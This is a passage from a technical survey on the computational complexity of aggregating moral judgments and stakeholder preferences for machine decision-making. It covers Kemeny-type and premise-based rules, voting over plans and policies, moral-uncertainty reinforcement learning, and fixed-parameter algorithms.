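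The premise-based rule is simple and gives a reason for every verdict, but it can override a unanimous judgment. We can adapt an abstract example from Endriss, Grandi and Porello to show this. Suppose three stakeholders each object to an action on a single ground: one only because it is dishonest, another only because it is dangerous, and the third only because it is unfair. All three agree that the action is objectionable on at least one of these grounds. But each ground is rejected by two votes to one, so the verdict under the rule is that the action is not objectionable on any of them.

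The premise-based rule also gives people a reason to lie. In the three-person dilemma, Chloe can get the verdict "permissible" by pretending to reject the principle. Endriss, Grandi and Porello use a different test, in which a lie succeeds only if the result matches more of the liar's true judgments overall. They prove that deciding whether a stakeholder can lie successfully is NP-complete, although the rule itself is easy to compute.

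### Rankings as sets of judgments

A ranking is also a set of yes-or-no judgments, one for each pair of options. The 20 stakeholders above give the same answers as the 20 voters whose rankings of a, b and c formed a Condorcet cycle. The harm claim corresponds to "b ranks above c", the principle to "a ranks above b", and the verdict to "a ranks above c". Ana's answers become the ranking a, b, c; Ben's become b, c, a; and Chloe's become c, a, b. The inconsistent majority judgments become the cycle. The Kemeny-type rule accepts all three statements, which gives the ranking a, b, c with 24 disagreements, just as Kemeny's rule did.

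A program that computes the Kemeny-type rule for every agenda can therefore also compute Kemeny's rule for rankings, so the Kemeny-type rule is at least as hard to compute. Endriss, Grandi and Porello used this connection to prove that deciding whether some best set contains given judgments is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Their version has no separate constraint, so they add the requirements for a ranking to the agenda as statements that every voter accepts. For m options, they include m² + 1 copies of each requirement, so violating one always adds more disagreement with the voters than it could remove. Madarasi's result for three voters also carries over, so the Kemeny-type rule is Θ₂ᵖ-hard even with only three stakeholders.

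As with Kemeny's rule, the problem is no harder than Θ₂ᵖ, because questions to an NP solver can find the lowest number of disagreements.

### Which rules are hard?

Jérôme Lang and Marija Slavkovik extended these results to the Slater-type rule and others in 2014, and Ulle Endriss and Ronald de Haan added the Young-type rule in 2015. In 2017, de Haan and Slavkovik studied several scoring and distance-based rules. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) completed the analysis for eleven rules that work on any agenda and always give consistent results. All eleven are at least Θ₂ᵖ-hard.

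| Rule | Deciding whether some outcome contains a given judgment |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each statement | Polynomial, but the result can be inconsistent |
| Premise-based, with the basic statements as premises | Polynomial |
| Average-voter: adopts the judgments of the stakeholder closest to the group | Polynomial |
| Kemeny-, Slater-, Young- and Dodgson-type, reversal-scoring | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
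| Ranked-agenda, fixed tie-breaking order | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ranked-agenda, all tie-breaking orders | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Δ₂ᵖ is like Θ₂ᵖ, except that the computer can query the NP solver many times and use each answer to choose the next query. Σ₂ᵖ is wider still and contains questions such as "Is there a choice of p that makes this formula true for every choice of q?"

The ranked-agenda and reversal-scoring rules can be harder to compute than the ranking rules they generalize because of the logic that connects the statements. The ranked-agenda rule generalizes ranked pairs, which takes polynomial time with a fixed tie-breaking order because it only has to check for cycles. With arbitrary statements, the program has to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the constraint and everything accepted so far, which is NP-complete. Reversal scoring generalizes the Borda rule, but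 computing a single judgment's score can require a search through consistent sets.

The hardness matters only for long agendas. A program can check all 4,096 ways to answer 12 statements, but there are more than a billion billion ways to answer 60. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, presents exact algorithms meant for practical use on several of the hard rules, including the Kemeny-type rule.

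### Constraints that make the problem easy

We can write down the same connections in several ways. In the dilemma, we could treat the verdict as a separate statement and add a constraint linking it to the premises, or we could put the compound statement "the harm claim and the principle are both true" on the agenda. The 2020 survey by Endriss and colleagues compares six formats, including one with separate constraints for the stakeholders and for the result. They prove hardness in the most restrictive format and matching upper limits in the most general one, so each of their eleven rules has the same classification in all six.

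*Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) shows that limiting what the constraints can express makes some rules easier to compute. Suppose every constraint connects at most two statements, as in "if the machine records a conversation, it must ask for consent". If each stakeholder's judgments are consistent, a majority vote on each statement is then consistent too. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if two majority judgments contradicted each other, that person would hold both. The Kemeny-type and Slater-type rules therefore follow the majority and take polynomial time. The restriction does not help every rule. Finding the set of judgments that minimizes the largest number of disagreements with any one stakeholder is Θ₂ᵖ-complete even if no constraints connect the statements.

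Moral principles often have more than one condition, as in "if an action causes serious harm and the victim has not consented, it is impermissible". Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses. The constraint in the discursive dilemma consists of Horn clauses, and the Kemeny-type and Slater-type rules remain Θ₂ᵖ-complete for such constraints. The ranked-agenda rule with a fixed tie-breaking order becomes easy to compute, because a program can quickly check whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent.

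De Haan's most useful language is decomposable negation normal form, or DNNF. It represents a constraint as a diagram of "and" and "or" steps in which parts joined by "and" never share a statement. A program can therefore score each part separately, add the scores at every "and", and keep the larger score at every "or". In the dilemma with 20 stakeholders, the diagram has two main branches:

- All three statements are true. This agrees with 15 + 13 + 8 = 36 individual judgments.
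- The verdict is false, and so is at least one premise. Rejecting the verdict agrees with 12 judgments. Rejecting the harm claim and keeping the principle adds 5 + 13 = 18, while keeping the harm claim and rejecting the principle adds 15 + 7 = 22. The better total is 34.

The first branch wins with 36 agreements and 24 disagreements out of 60. This method takes polynomial time in the size of the diagram, and similar methods work for the Slater-type and reversal-scoring rules. The ranked-agenda rule with a fixed order is easy too, but the Young-type rule is still Θ₂ᵖ-complete.

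Any constraint can be written as a DNNF diagram, although the conversion may take exponential time and the diagram may be exponentially large. A machine's designers could convert the constraint once, before collecting any judgments, and reuse the diagram for every decision that uses it. This would suit a machine such as Stenseke's self-driving ambulance, which has to decide quickly but may apply the same principles for years. If the diagram is small enough, the designers can also calculate the longest possible delay in advance.

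Some constraints, such as a spending limit, are easy to convert. The diagram for a spending limit only has to track how much money is left, so its size grows roughly with the number of projects times the budget. Conversion is also fast if the connections between statements are nearly tree-like, with few loops. But the method doesn't help with Kemeny's rule for rankings. A polynomial-time way to write "this is a ranking" as a DNNF diagram would make the rule easy to compute, so none exists unless P = NP.

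### Proposals for machines

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, by Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), argues that combining preferences alone can produce outcomes that violate ethical principles. They propose combining preferences with values and ethical rules, using hard constraints for basic ethical laws and ranked, context-dependent rules for common-sense morality. They also ask whether a system could represent ethical principles as the preferences of a dummy voter. In judgment aggregation, this choice matters because other voters can outvote a dummy voter but cannot override a constraint on the result. The paper is a research proposal and does not choose among the aggregation rules above.

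Baum and Slavkovik cite two more specific proposals for machines with several stakeholders. The Jiminy Advisor, which Beishui Liao and colleagues described in 2023, represents each stakeholder's ethical views as a system of norms. When the norms conflict, it first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the conflict, then tries combining their norms. If both steps fail, it uses rules about the context to decide which stakeholder takes priority.

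In 2024, Ana Ozaki and colleagues proposed a different method in which stakeholders give a machine rules of conduct written as Horn clauses. An algorithm then looks for a middle ground between conflicting rules. When three conditions hold, a middle ground is guaranteed to exist and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time. They tested the algorithm on data from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Neither this method nor the Jiminy Advisor minimizes the number of disagreements, so the hardness of the Kemeny-type rule does not directly apply to them.

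A designer who uses the Kemeny-type rule has to word the agenda carefully. Suppose the machine also asks the 20 stakeholders whether it "must not perform the action", and everyone gives the same answer as for "it is impermissible". Accepting every statement now causes 5 + 7 + 12 + 12 = 36 disagreements, while accepting only the harm claim causes 5 + 13 + 8 + 8 = 34. The result changes from "impermissible" to "permissible", although nobody has changed their mind. The hardness proof by Endriss, Grandi and Porello also uses copies of a statement to give it more weight. The ranked-agenda rule still returns "impermissible", because it accepts the harm claim and the principle before it reaches either version of the verdict.

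## What happens when the options are whole plans?

A voting rule starts from a list of options, but a machine that plans several steps ahead may have too many possible plans to list. If it has k yes/no choices to make, it has 2ᵏ possible plans, or about a billion for 30 choices. The number grows faster if the order of the actions matters. By Stenseke's formulas, a machine can pick one or more of four actions in 15 ways, or 64 if it also chooses their order. With ten actions, the numbers are 1,023 and 9,864,100.

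Elections usually have many voters and few candidates. Greene and colleagues point out that groups of artificial agents often have few voters and a very large number of options built from combinations of features.

### Fast rules and long lists

The Borda rule takes polynomial time in the number of options, but that number grows exponentially with the number of choices. Scoring every plan is like checking every combination of ingredients in Stenseke's salad example, which takes a fast computer a second for 30 ingredients and decades for 60. Rules that use pairwise majorities take much longer. Thirty choices give 5.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of plans, and comparing a billion pairs a second would take 18 years per voter. The Schulze method takes m³ steps for m plans, which would take 39 billion years at the same speed.

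The same problem arises with policies, which specify an action for every state the machine might reach. Three actions in each of 20 states give about 3.5 billion policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) calls a Borda count over all of them "patently impractical" and instead represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. These points form a geometric space, and a voter's Borda score for a policy becomes the share of the space's volume that contains policies the voter likes less. A randomized algorithm can estimate such volumes in polynomial time, but finding the policy with the highest total score still requires a search. *Policy Aggregation* leaves the complexity of that search open and uses mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

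Volume is a measure on the set of options, and MacAskill proposed using such a measure to stop near-copies from changing a Borda result. Tarsney's doubts about these measures also apply to volume. Suppose there is one state and two actions. Policies that take the first action more than half the time fill half of the policy space. If a designer lists that action twice under different names, the policies that take it more than half the time, counting both names, fill three quarters of the space.

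### Voting on each choice separately

An obvious shortcut is to hold k separate votes. Suppose 20 stakeholders advise a machine that sends supplies to a flooded village. It can send any combination of a clinic, a pump and a generator, but sending all three would leave no fuel for the return trip, so everyone ranks that plan last.

| Stakeholders | Ranking of the eight plans |
|---|---|
| 8 | clinic and pump; clinic; pump; clinic and generator; pump and generator; generator; nothing; all three |
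| 7 | pump and generator; pump; generator; clinic and pump; clinic and generator; clinic; nothing; all three |
| 5 | clinic and generator; generator; clinic; pump and generator; clinic and pump; pump; nothing; all three |

If the stakeholders vote on each item according to their favourite plan, the clinic wins by 13 to 7, the pump by 15 to 5 and the generator by 12 to 8. The machine then sends all three, which every stakeholder considers the worst plan. A Borda count over the eight plans gives that plan no points and chooses the clinic and pump, which get 99. In 1998, Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker described a similar paradox in which the winning combination is nobody's first choice.

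The lecture slides *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024) list voting on the issues in sequence as one way to avoid the paradox. Suppose the stakeholders vote on the clinic first, then the pump, then the generator, each time voting in line with their favourite of the plans still possible. They approve the clinic and the pump, then unanimously reject the generator. If they vote on the generator first and the clinic second, they approve both and reject the pump. If they vote on the pump first and the generator second, they reject the clinic. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the plan. Sequential voting is safer if the issues can be ordered so that nobody's view on one depends on a later one, because voters then don't have to guess the later results.

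### Compact ballots

Voting on whole plans requires a way for voters to describe a ranking of a billion plans without listing them all. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records the answer a voter prefers for each choice, other things being equal, and the other choices that preference depends on. Greene and colleagues give the example of preferring to drive slowly rather than fast on a country road. If each choice depends on at most two others, a voter needs at most 120 such statements to cover 30 choices.

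In a CP-net, one plan beats another if a series of single changes, each an improvement according to the statements, leads from the second to the first. Finding a voter's favourite plan is easy if no choices depend on each other in a circle, because a program can then settle them in order. Comparing two plans can be much harder because the series may be extremely long. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) proves that this comparison is PSPACE-complete if the network may contain circles. If there are no circles and a short series is always enough, deciding whether a majority of voters prefer one plan to another is NP-complete. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) analyses this and related problems.

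CP-nets also leave many pairs of plans unranked and are poorly suited to principles about time, such as "never leave a patient alone before help arrives". *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) describes CP-nets as insufficient for plans and uses temporal logic to express a robot's values.

A lexicographic preference tree ranks every pair of plans. The voter names the most important choice and the preferred answer to it, then the next most important, and so on. Later preferences may depend on earlier answers. To compare two plans, a program goes down the tree to the first choice where they differ.

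Borda points are easy to read from such a tree. With three yes-or-no choices, a plan gets four points if it gives the voter's preferred answer to the most important choice, two for the second and one for the third. If nobody's preferences are conditional, a program can add up these points separately for each choice. With 30 choices, it needs only 30 sums to find the Borda winner among about a billion plans.

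Conditional preferences make the Borda rule NP-hard on these trees, as Jérôme Lang, Jérôme Mengin and Lirong Xia proved in 2012. We can see why with a reduction from Max-Cut, the network-splitting problem that Peters and Madarasi used for Kemeny's rule. Each point of the network becomes a choice between the left and right sides. For a link between points i and j, we add two voters:

- Both care most about i, but one wants it on the left and the other on the right.
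- Both care next about j, and want it on the opposite side from i.
- Both rank the remaining points in the same order of importance, but one wants them all on the left and the other wants them all on the right.

The two voters' scores for i and for the remaining points add up to the same total for every plan. Only their shared preference about j changes the total, which is higher for plans in which the link crosses. The Borda winner is therefore a plan with as many crossing links as possible.

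### Voting at every step

A machine can avoid listing whole plans by having the theories vote on one action at a time, based on its long-term effects. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to do this by trial and error. Their methods follow a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its numbers. They tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit between one and ten people. In these tests, utilitarianism counts every harm, while the deontological theory counts only harms that the agent causes.

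Under Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network and an equal budget of votes. At every step, the networks spend votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each network learns to spend its votes in the way that best serves its theory.

In the simplest world, the agent can divert the trolley from X people to one bystander. Utilitarianism should have more influence when X is larger, but the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X. The agent made only one decision, so saving votes had no benefit, and each theory's network used all its votes. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode and hid the stakes of the second, the networks learned to save votes, and the outcome began to depend on X.

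A second world has a compromise option:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, even when the credences were nearly equal, because the stronger theory could always impose its first choice.

Variance voting, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for theories without a common scale, removes the strategy. The program rescales each theory's estimates of the actions' future value by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets. When X is 5, the two columns in the table have the same spread, so with equal credences we can add them. Diverting the trolley then scores −3, and each of the other actions scores −5. In the experiments, variance voting also chose this compromise when the credences were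 similar.

However, variance voting is sensitive to options that every theory rejects. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Under variance voting, the agent never took it, but in many cases it did nothing where it had previously diverted the trolley to the one bystander. Nash voting was unaffected. We can estimate the size of the effect on variance voting by treating each episode as one decision and assuming X is evenly distributed from 1 to 10. The new action multiplies the spread of the utilitarian values by about 54 and that of the deontological values by about 9, which cuts utilitarianism's relative influence to a sixth. With equal credences, this raises the value X must exceed for the agent to divert the trolley from 6 to 32. Deleting actions that every theory rejects would solve this case, but the problem would return if a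 theory that favours doomsday had even a tiny credence.

The agent can also start a plan and not finish it. In one world, it must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Under a standard training method, the utilitarian estimate was calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. This produced a strong utilitarian vote for the lie, but the later vote often went against pushing, so the lie achieved nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each theory's estimate on what the combined agent actually does next.

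They also considered choosing a theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the credences, and rejected it. If shutting down the Internet is best according to a theory with a credence of 0.1%, that theory has a 63% chance of being chosen at least once in 1,000 steps.

Counting the votes at every step took little work because these agents had only four moves, and each training run took less than a day on one processor. Learning how to vote was less reliable. Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable strategy, and Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which their variance-voting algorithm switches back and forth forever.

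### Comparing whole policies

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that compares complete policies under several moral theories. It first discards any policy that another policy matches in every respect and beats in at least one. It then checks every possible outcome of each remaining policy. An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some theory, another policy led to a better outcome and was also the better choice beforehand. If a company researches a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives instead of making a beauty product, the drug's failure does not count against the decision, because the beauty product was not the better choice beforehand. The planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against each policy, counting an outcome once for each objection to it, and picks the policy with the lowest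 total.

In their test case, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If Hal's and Carla's welfare have equal priority, the planner has Hal take the insulin, with a regret score of 0.109. Adding a theory that forbids stealing raises the score to 0.237 but does not change the decision. If that theory permits stealing with compensation, Hal also leaves as much money as possible, and the score is 0.147. If Carla's welfare has priority, Hal must wait.

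This problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and a laptop solved each version in less than a tenth of a second. But a policy can have exponentially many histories, and the planner compares each policy's histories with those of the other policies. Kolker and colleagues expect the planner's running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

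### When one theory's ballot is hard to fill in

Even when votes are easy to count, each theory must first evaluate the plans. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) studies how hard it is to decide whether a given plan is permissible. In its model, actions have predictable effects, and a designer assigns moral values to actions and facts. The table includes the theories' verdicts on two ways of saving five people from a trolley: pulling a lever to divert it towards one person, and pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

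| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Lever | Push | Deciding permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Skipping parts of it would not avoid any harm that remains at the end | No | No | coNP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to its goal | Yes | No | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | It passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, has a good goal, and does more good than harm | Yes | No | coNP-complete |
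| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any harm that remains at the end | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No plan leads to a better final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

Deontology is easy to check because a program only has to examine each action once. The do-no-harm principle is harder because several actions may each be enough to cause the same harm. If a robot floods a room by turning on two taps, skipping either action alone would not prevent the flood, so the program may have to consider every subset of the plan's actions. Lindner and colleagues prove hardness by encoding a 3-SAT formula in a plan with one action for each variable. Keeping or skipping an action corresponds to making its variable true or false, and some choice of actions avoids the harm exactly when the formula has a solution.

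For utilitarianism, the program must compare the plan with every alternative, including very long ones. The hardness proof takes any planning problem and adds two facts worth one point each. One action achieves the first fact immediately, but the second can be achieved only after the original problem is solved. The one-action plan is therefore permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

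This difficulty remains even with a simple voting rule. My Favourite Theory only selects the theory with the highest credence, but if that theory is utilitarianism, the machine still has to find the plan that utilitarianism ranks highest.

A shortlist changes which theories are hard to apply. If a planner has already produced ten plans, a program can quickly rank them by utilitarianism by simulating each plan and adding up the values in its final state. A shortlist doesn't make the do-no-harm principle easier to apply, because the program must still check subsets of each plan's parts, though a short plan has few of them. Voters also cannot choose a plan that the planner left off the shortlist.

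## When can the exact winner still be found?

Suppose several moral theories have ranked a planner's shortlist of plans for a machine. Peters and Madarasi proved in 2026 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with three equally weighted voters, but a program may still find the exact result quickly if some feature of the rankings keeps the search small. Complexity theorists study such cases by singling out one quantity k, called a parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial in the input size. The function f may grow extremely fast, but if k is small, the rest of the input can be large.

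### Short lists of options

Trying every ranking repeats a lot of work. With ten options, the best order for the last eight is the same whichever of the other two comes first. A dynamic program avoids the repetition by storing the best result for every subset of the options. For Kemeny's rule it works like this:

1. For each pair of options, add up the weight of the voters who prefer each one to the other.
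2. Give every subset with a single option a cost of zero.
3. Go through the larger subsets in order of size and try each option in the subset on top. Its cost is the weight of the voters who prefer each of the subset's other options to it, plus the stored cost of the subset without it. Store the lowest cost and the option that achieved it.
4. At the full set, read off the top option, then the top option of what remains, and so on.

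In the 20-voter example, the table has these entries:

| Subset | Cost with each option on top | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a: 7; b: 13 | 7, with a on top |
| b, c | b: 5; c: 15 | 5, with b on top |
| a, c | a: 12; c: 8 | 8, with c on top |
| a, b, c | a: 7 + 12 + 5 = 24; b: 13 + 5 + 8 = 26; c: 8 + 15 + 7 = 30 | 24, with a on top |

The result is a, b, c, with 24 disagreements, as before. The method is exact because, in the best ranking, the options below the top one must be in their own best order. Otherwise, reordering them would reduce the number of disagreements without affecting any comparison with the top option.

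*Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance*, by Betzler, Fellows and colleagues, gives the running time as 2ᵐ × m² × n for m options and n voters. If the program first counts the pairwise preferences, the main computation does not depend on n. The times below assume a billion additions, or a billion rankings, per second.

| Options | Subsets to store | Time to fill the table | Time to try every ranking |
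|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 23 millionths of a second | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 seconds | 77 years |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4 minutes | 8 million billion years |
| 50 | 1.1 million billion | 22 years | about 10⁴⁸ years |

The dynamic program runs out of memory before running time becomes the limit. At eight bytes per entry, its table for 50 options would take up nine million gigabytes. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) left the dynamic program out of its tests with 50 and 100 options for this reason. Bredereck (2010), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, solved real profiles of up to 30 options exactly. The data came from search engines and sports competitions, including Formula One seasons in which each race is a voter. The number of voters did not noticeably affect the running time.

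The dynamic program accepts credences directly, since it only needs the total weight on each side of a pair. It can also reveal ties if it stores several of the best rankings for each subset instead of one, as in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023). A machine can then check whether a different action would have been equally good.

### Voters who nearly agree

Betzler and colleagues looked for other parameters that make Kemeny's rule tractable. Limiting the number of voters does not make it tractable unless P = NP, because the rule is already hard for a small fixed number of voters.

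The exact winner can be found quickly when the Kemeny score, the number of disagreements between the best ranking and the voters, is small. A program picks options that the voters order differently, tries each possible order, and abandons a branch once it has more than k disagreements. Bredereck reduced the bound on this search's running time from about 1.53ᵏ to 1.5079ᵏ. But the score is often large. In the 20-voter example it is 24, so the bound is about 19,000 steps for a problem with six possible rankings. With 200 voters in the same proportions, the score is 240 and the bound has 43 digits.

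The average distance between voters is a better parameter, because it doesn't grow with the number of voters. Let d be this distance, the average number of pairs of options that two voters order differently, rounded up. Betzler and colleagues prove that every option's position in a Kemeny ranking is less than d places from its average position in the votes.

The proof starts with a voter who is at least as close to the others as the average voter is. That voter's ranking has fewer than d × n disagreements with the whole profile, so the Kemeny ranking does too. If a ranking puts an option d or more places from its average position, the gaps between the option's position in that ranking and its positions in the n votes add up to at least d × n places. Each place requires at least one disagreement about a pair, so that ranking has at least d × n disagreements and cannot be the Kemeny ranking.

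So at most 4d options can compete for any one position. A program fills in the ranking from the top, and at each position it tries every contender and every way of dividing the remaining contenders into those above and those below. There are at most 2⁴ᵈ = 16ᵈ divisions, however many options there are. An earlier algorithm took about (3k + 1)! steps, where k is the largest distance between any two voters. For a distance of 5, that is about 21 trillion, while 16⁵ is about a million.

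If we ignore polynomial factors, this method is faster than the table of subsets only if d is less than a quarter of the number of options. With 30 options, two voters must disagree, on average, about at most seven of the 435 pairs. The method is therefore most useful for long lists on which voters almost agree.

Unanimity can help even when the average distance is large. Suppose three voters submit these rankings, an example from Bredereck:

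- a, b, y, c, d
- b, a, y, c, d
- a, b, y, d, c

All three put a and b above y, and c and d below it, so a program can fix y in third place and solve two separate problems with two options each.

### Dodgson's and Young's rules with few options

The number of possible rankings under Kemeny's rule depends only on the number of options. For Dodgson's and Young's rules, a program searches through changes to the votes, and the number of possible changes grows with the number of voters.

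A program can limit this growth by grouping voters who submit the same ranking. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, so a million voters form at most 120 groups, and the program only has to decide how many voters in each group to change. Both rules are therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of options, but their algorithms need much more computation than Kemeny's table of subsets. According to Knop and colleagues, the only known method for more than 25 years was one by Bartholdi and colleagues. Its running time is doubly exponential, like 2 to the power 2ᵐ, which is 4.3 billion for five options and 18 billion billion for six. A later algorithm's running time is only singly exponential.

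The two rules differ when an option is close to being the Condorcet winner. Suppose we want to know whether k swaps are enough to make option x the Condorcet winner under Dodgson's rule. Each swap gains x one vote against one rival, so k swaps can be enough only if x lacks at most k votes in total. A program can go through the voters one at a time, tracking how many votes x still lacks against each rival. There are at most 2ᵏ combinations of missing votes to track, and for each voter the program tries raising x by anything from zero to k places. With ten swaps and 1,000 voters, this takes about 11 million steps.

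Tracking missing votes in the same way doesn't work for Young's rule. Removing a voter can help x against one rival and hurt it against another, so the number of missing votes can rise as well as fall. Trying every set of ten voters out of 1,000 would mean checking 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

### Options on a scale

Some options have a natural order, such as when a machine must decide whether to keep a recording for a day, a week, a month or a year. Preferences are single-peaked if every voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone whose favourite is a week must prefer a month to a year, but may rank a day above or below a month.

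Single-peaked preferences cannot produce a Condorcet cycle, as Duncan Black showed in 1948. For any three options in the order x, y, z along the scale, nobody ranks y last of the three. Everyone who prefers x to y therefore has the ranking x, y, z. If a majority prefers x to y, the same majority prefers x to z, so there is no cycle from x to y to z and back to x. The same argument, starting from z, rules out a cycle in the other direction.

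If there are no ties either, all three rules choose the Condorcet winner, which is the median voter's favourite. Julia, a judge choosing among conviction, retrial and acquittal, fits this pattern because none of her three theories ranks a retrial last. Her credences in the theories that favour each option are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, in that order. The running total passes one half at the retrial, so the retrial wins.

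Elkind and colleagues give an algorithm that tests whether a profile is single-peaked in time proportional to its size. Some profiles can also be ruled out by hand. Only the two ends of the scale can come last in a ranking, so a profile in which three different options come last cannot be single-peaked. The 20-voter example fails this check, and so does the case of Jane, the military commander, where each of the four options is last according to some theory. Computing the Kemeny ranking of a single-peaked profile doesn't require finding the scale, because a program can follow the majority preference between each pair of options.

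A similar condition orders the voters instead of the options. Preferences are single-crossing if we can line up the voters so that, for every pair of options, those who prefer one of them are all at one end. The median voter's ranking then agrees with every majority. Moral theories might sometimes line up like this, for example from purely consequentialist to purely duty-based. Julia's theories do, with common-sense morality in the middle, and the Kemeny ranking is the common-sense one, which puts retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last.

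Two dimensions help much less. With two-dimensional Euclidean preferences, voters and options are points on a plane, and each voter prefers nearer options. If three options form a triangle, each of the six possible rankings matches some point on the plane, so the 20-voter cycle fits this model. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one definition of multidimensional single-peaked preferences, every profile of up to four options qualifies in two dimensions and every profile of up to 16 qualifies in three. If stakeholders weigh both safety and privacy, for example, their preferences may have a lot of structure without giving Kemeny's rule a comparable guarantee.

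### Typical profiles

Even if a profile has no special structure, hard cases might be too rare to matter much. Dodgson's rule offers the best evidence for this. A greedy algorithm tries to find an option's Dodgson score by looking for swaps that are certain not to be wasted. Suppose x needs three more votes against y, and at least three voters rank y directly above x. Then three swaps are enough, and fewer would not work. Each voter ranks at most one option directly above x, so the swaps for different rivals never need the same voter. If there are enough such voters for every rival, the algorithm adds up the missing votes and reports the total as definitely correct. Otherwise it reports only "maybe".

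In the 20-voter example, a needs three votes against c, and seven voters rank c directly above a, so the algorithm's score for a is guaranteed to be correct. Its scores for b and c are also guaranteed, and it returns the scores 3, 4 and 6 without any search.

McCabe-Dansted and colleagues, and Homan and Hemaspaandra, showed that such algorithms succeed with high probability if every voter's ranking is equally likely to be any of the m! possibilities. A given rival is directly above x in about n/m of the votes, while x typically needs only about √n more votes to beat that rival. There are therefore enough useful swaps once the number of voters is well above the square of the number of options.

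Real preferences are not uniformly random, so Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, study semi-random profiles, which are determined partly by an adversary and partly by chance. In one of their models, the adversary picks a ranking for each voter. The voter submits that ranking with probability 1/m, where m is the number of options, and otherwise submits a random one. With ten options, the adversary controls about a tenth of the votes.

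Dodgson's rule stays easy to compute in this model. Xia and Zheng prove that the greedy algorithm fails to guarantee that its score for an option is correct with probability at most 2(m − 1)e^(−n/72m²). With ten options and 100,000 voters, this bound is about 1 in 60,000. With 10,000 voters, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing, although the algorithm may still do well.

Kemeny's rule stays hard in the same model. Unless NP = ZPP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some ranking has at most a given number of disagreements, even if the algorithm may admit failure on a small share of profiles. (ZPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve without error in polynomial expected time. Most complexity theorists believe it is smaller than NP.) The proof uses on the order of m¹⁵ voters for m options, or about a million billion voters for ten options. With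 that many voters, the random votes nearly cancel out and the adversary's small influence determines the majorities. A little randomness therefore does not remove the hardness in principle, but the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble in an electorate of ordinary size.

Dodgson's rule loses its advantage if voters have firm preferences only about their favourites. Xia and Zheng, with recommender systems in mind, model this by assuming that some available distribution almost always produces the same top K options in the same order, where K is a fixed root of m, such as √m. The rest of the ranking may be completely random. Under this assumption, Dodgson's and Young's rules are both hard unless NP = ZPP, because the adversary can put a hard profile in the top places and fill the random places below with irrelevant options that don't affect the scores. Kemeny's rule is also hard, since this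 assumption is stronger than the one its hardness proof needs.

For uniformly random votes, Xia and Zheng conjecture that Young's rule is usually easy and Kemeny's is still hard.

### What solvers can do

Experiments with Kemeny's rule are more encouraging than the theorems. Most exact solvers treat the rule as an integer program. For each pair of options x and y, a variable is 1 if x ranks above y and 0 otherwise. Constraints rule out cycles among any three options. With 100 options, the program has 4,950 variables and constraints for 161,700 groups of three.

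The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the number of disagreements. If the answer contains fractions, it picks one of the fractional variables, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each. It drops a branch if its lower limit is no smaller than the number of disagreements in the best ranking found so far.

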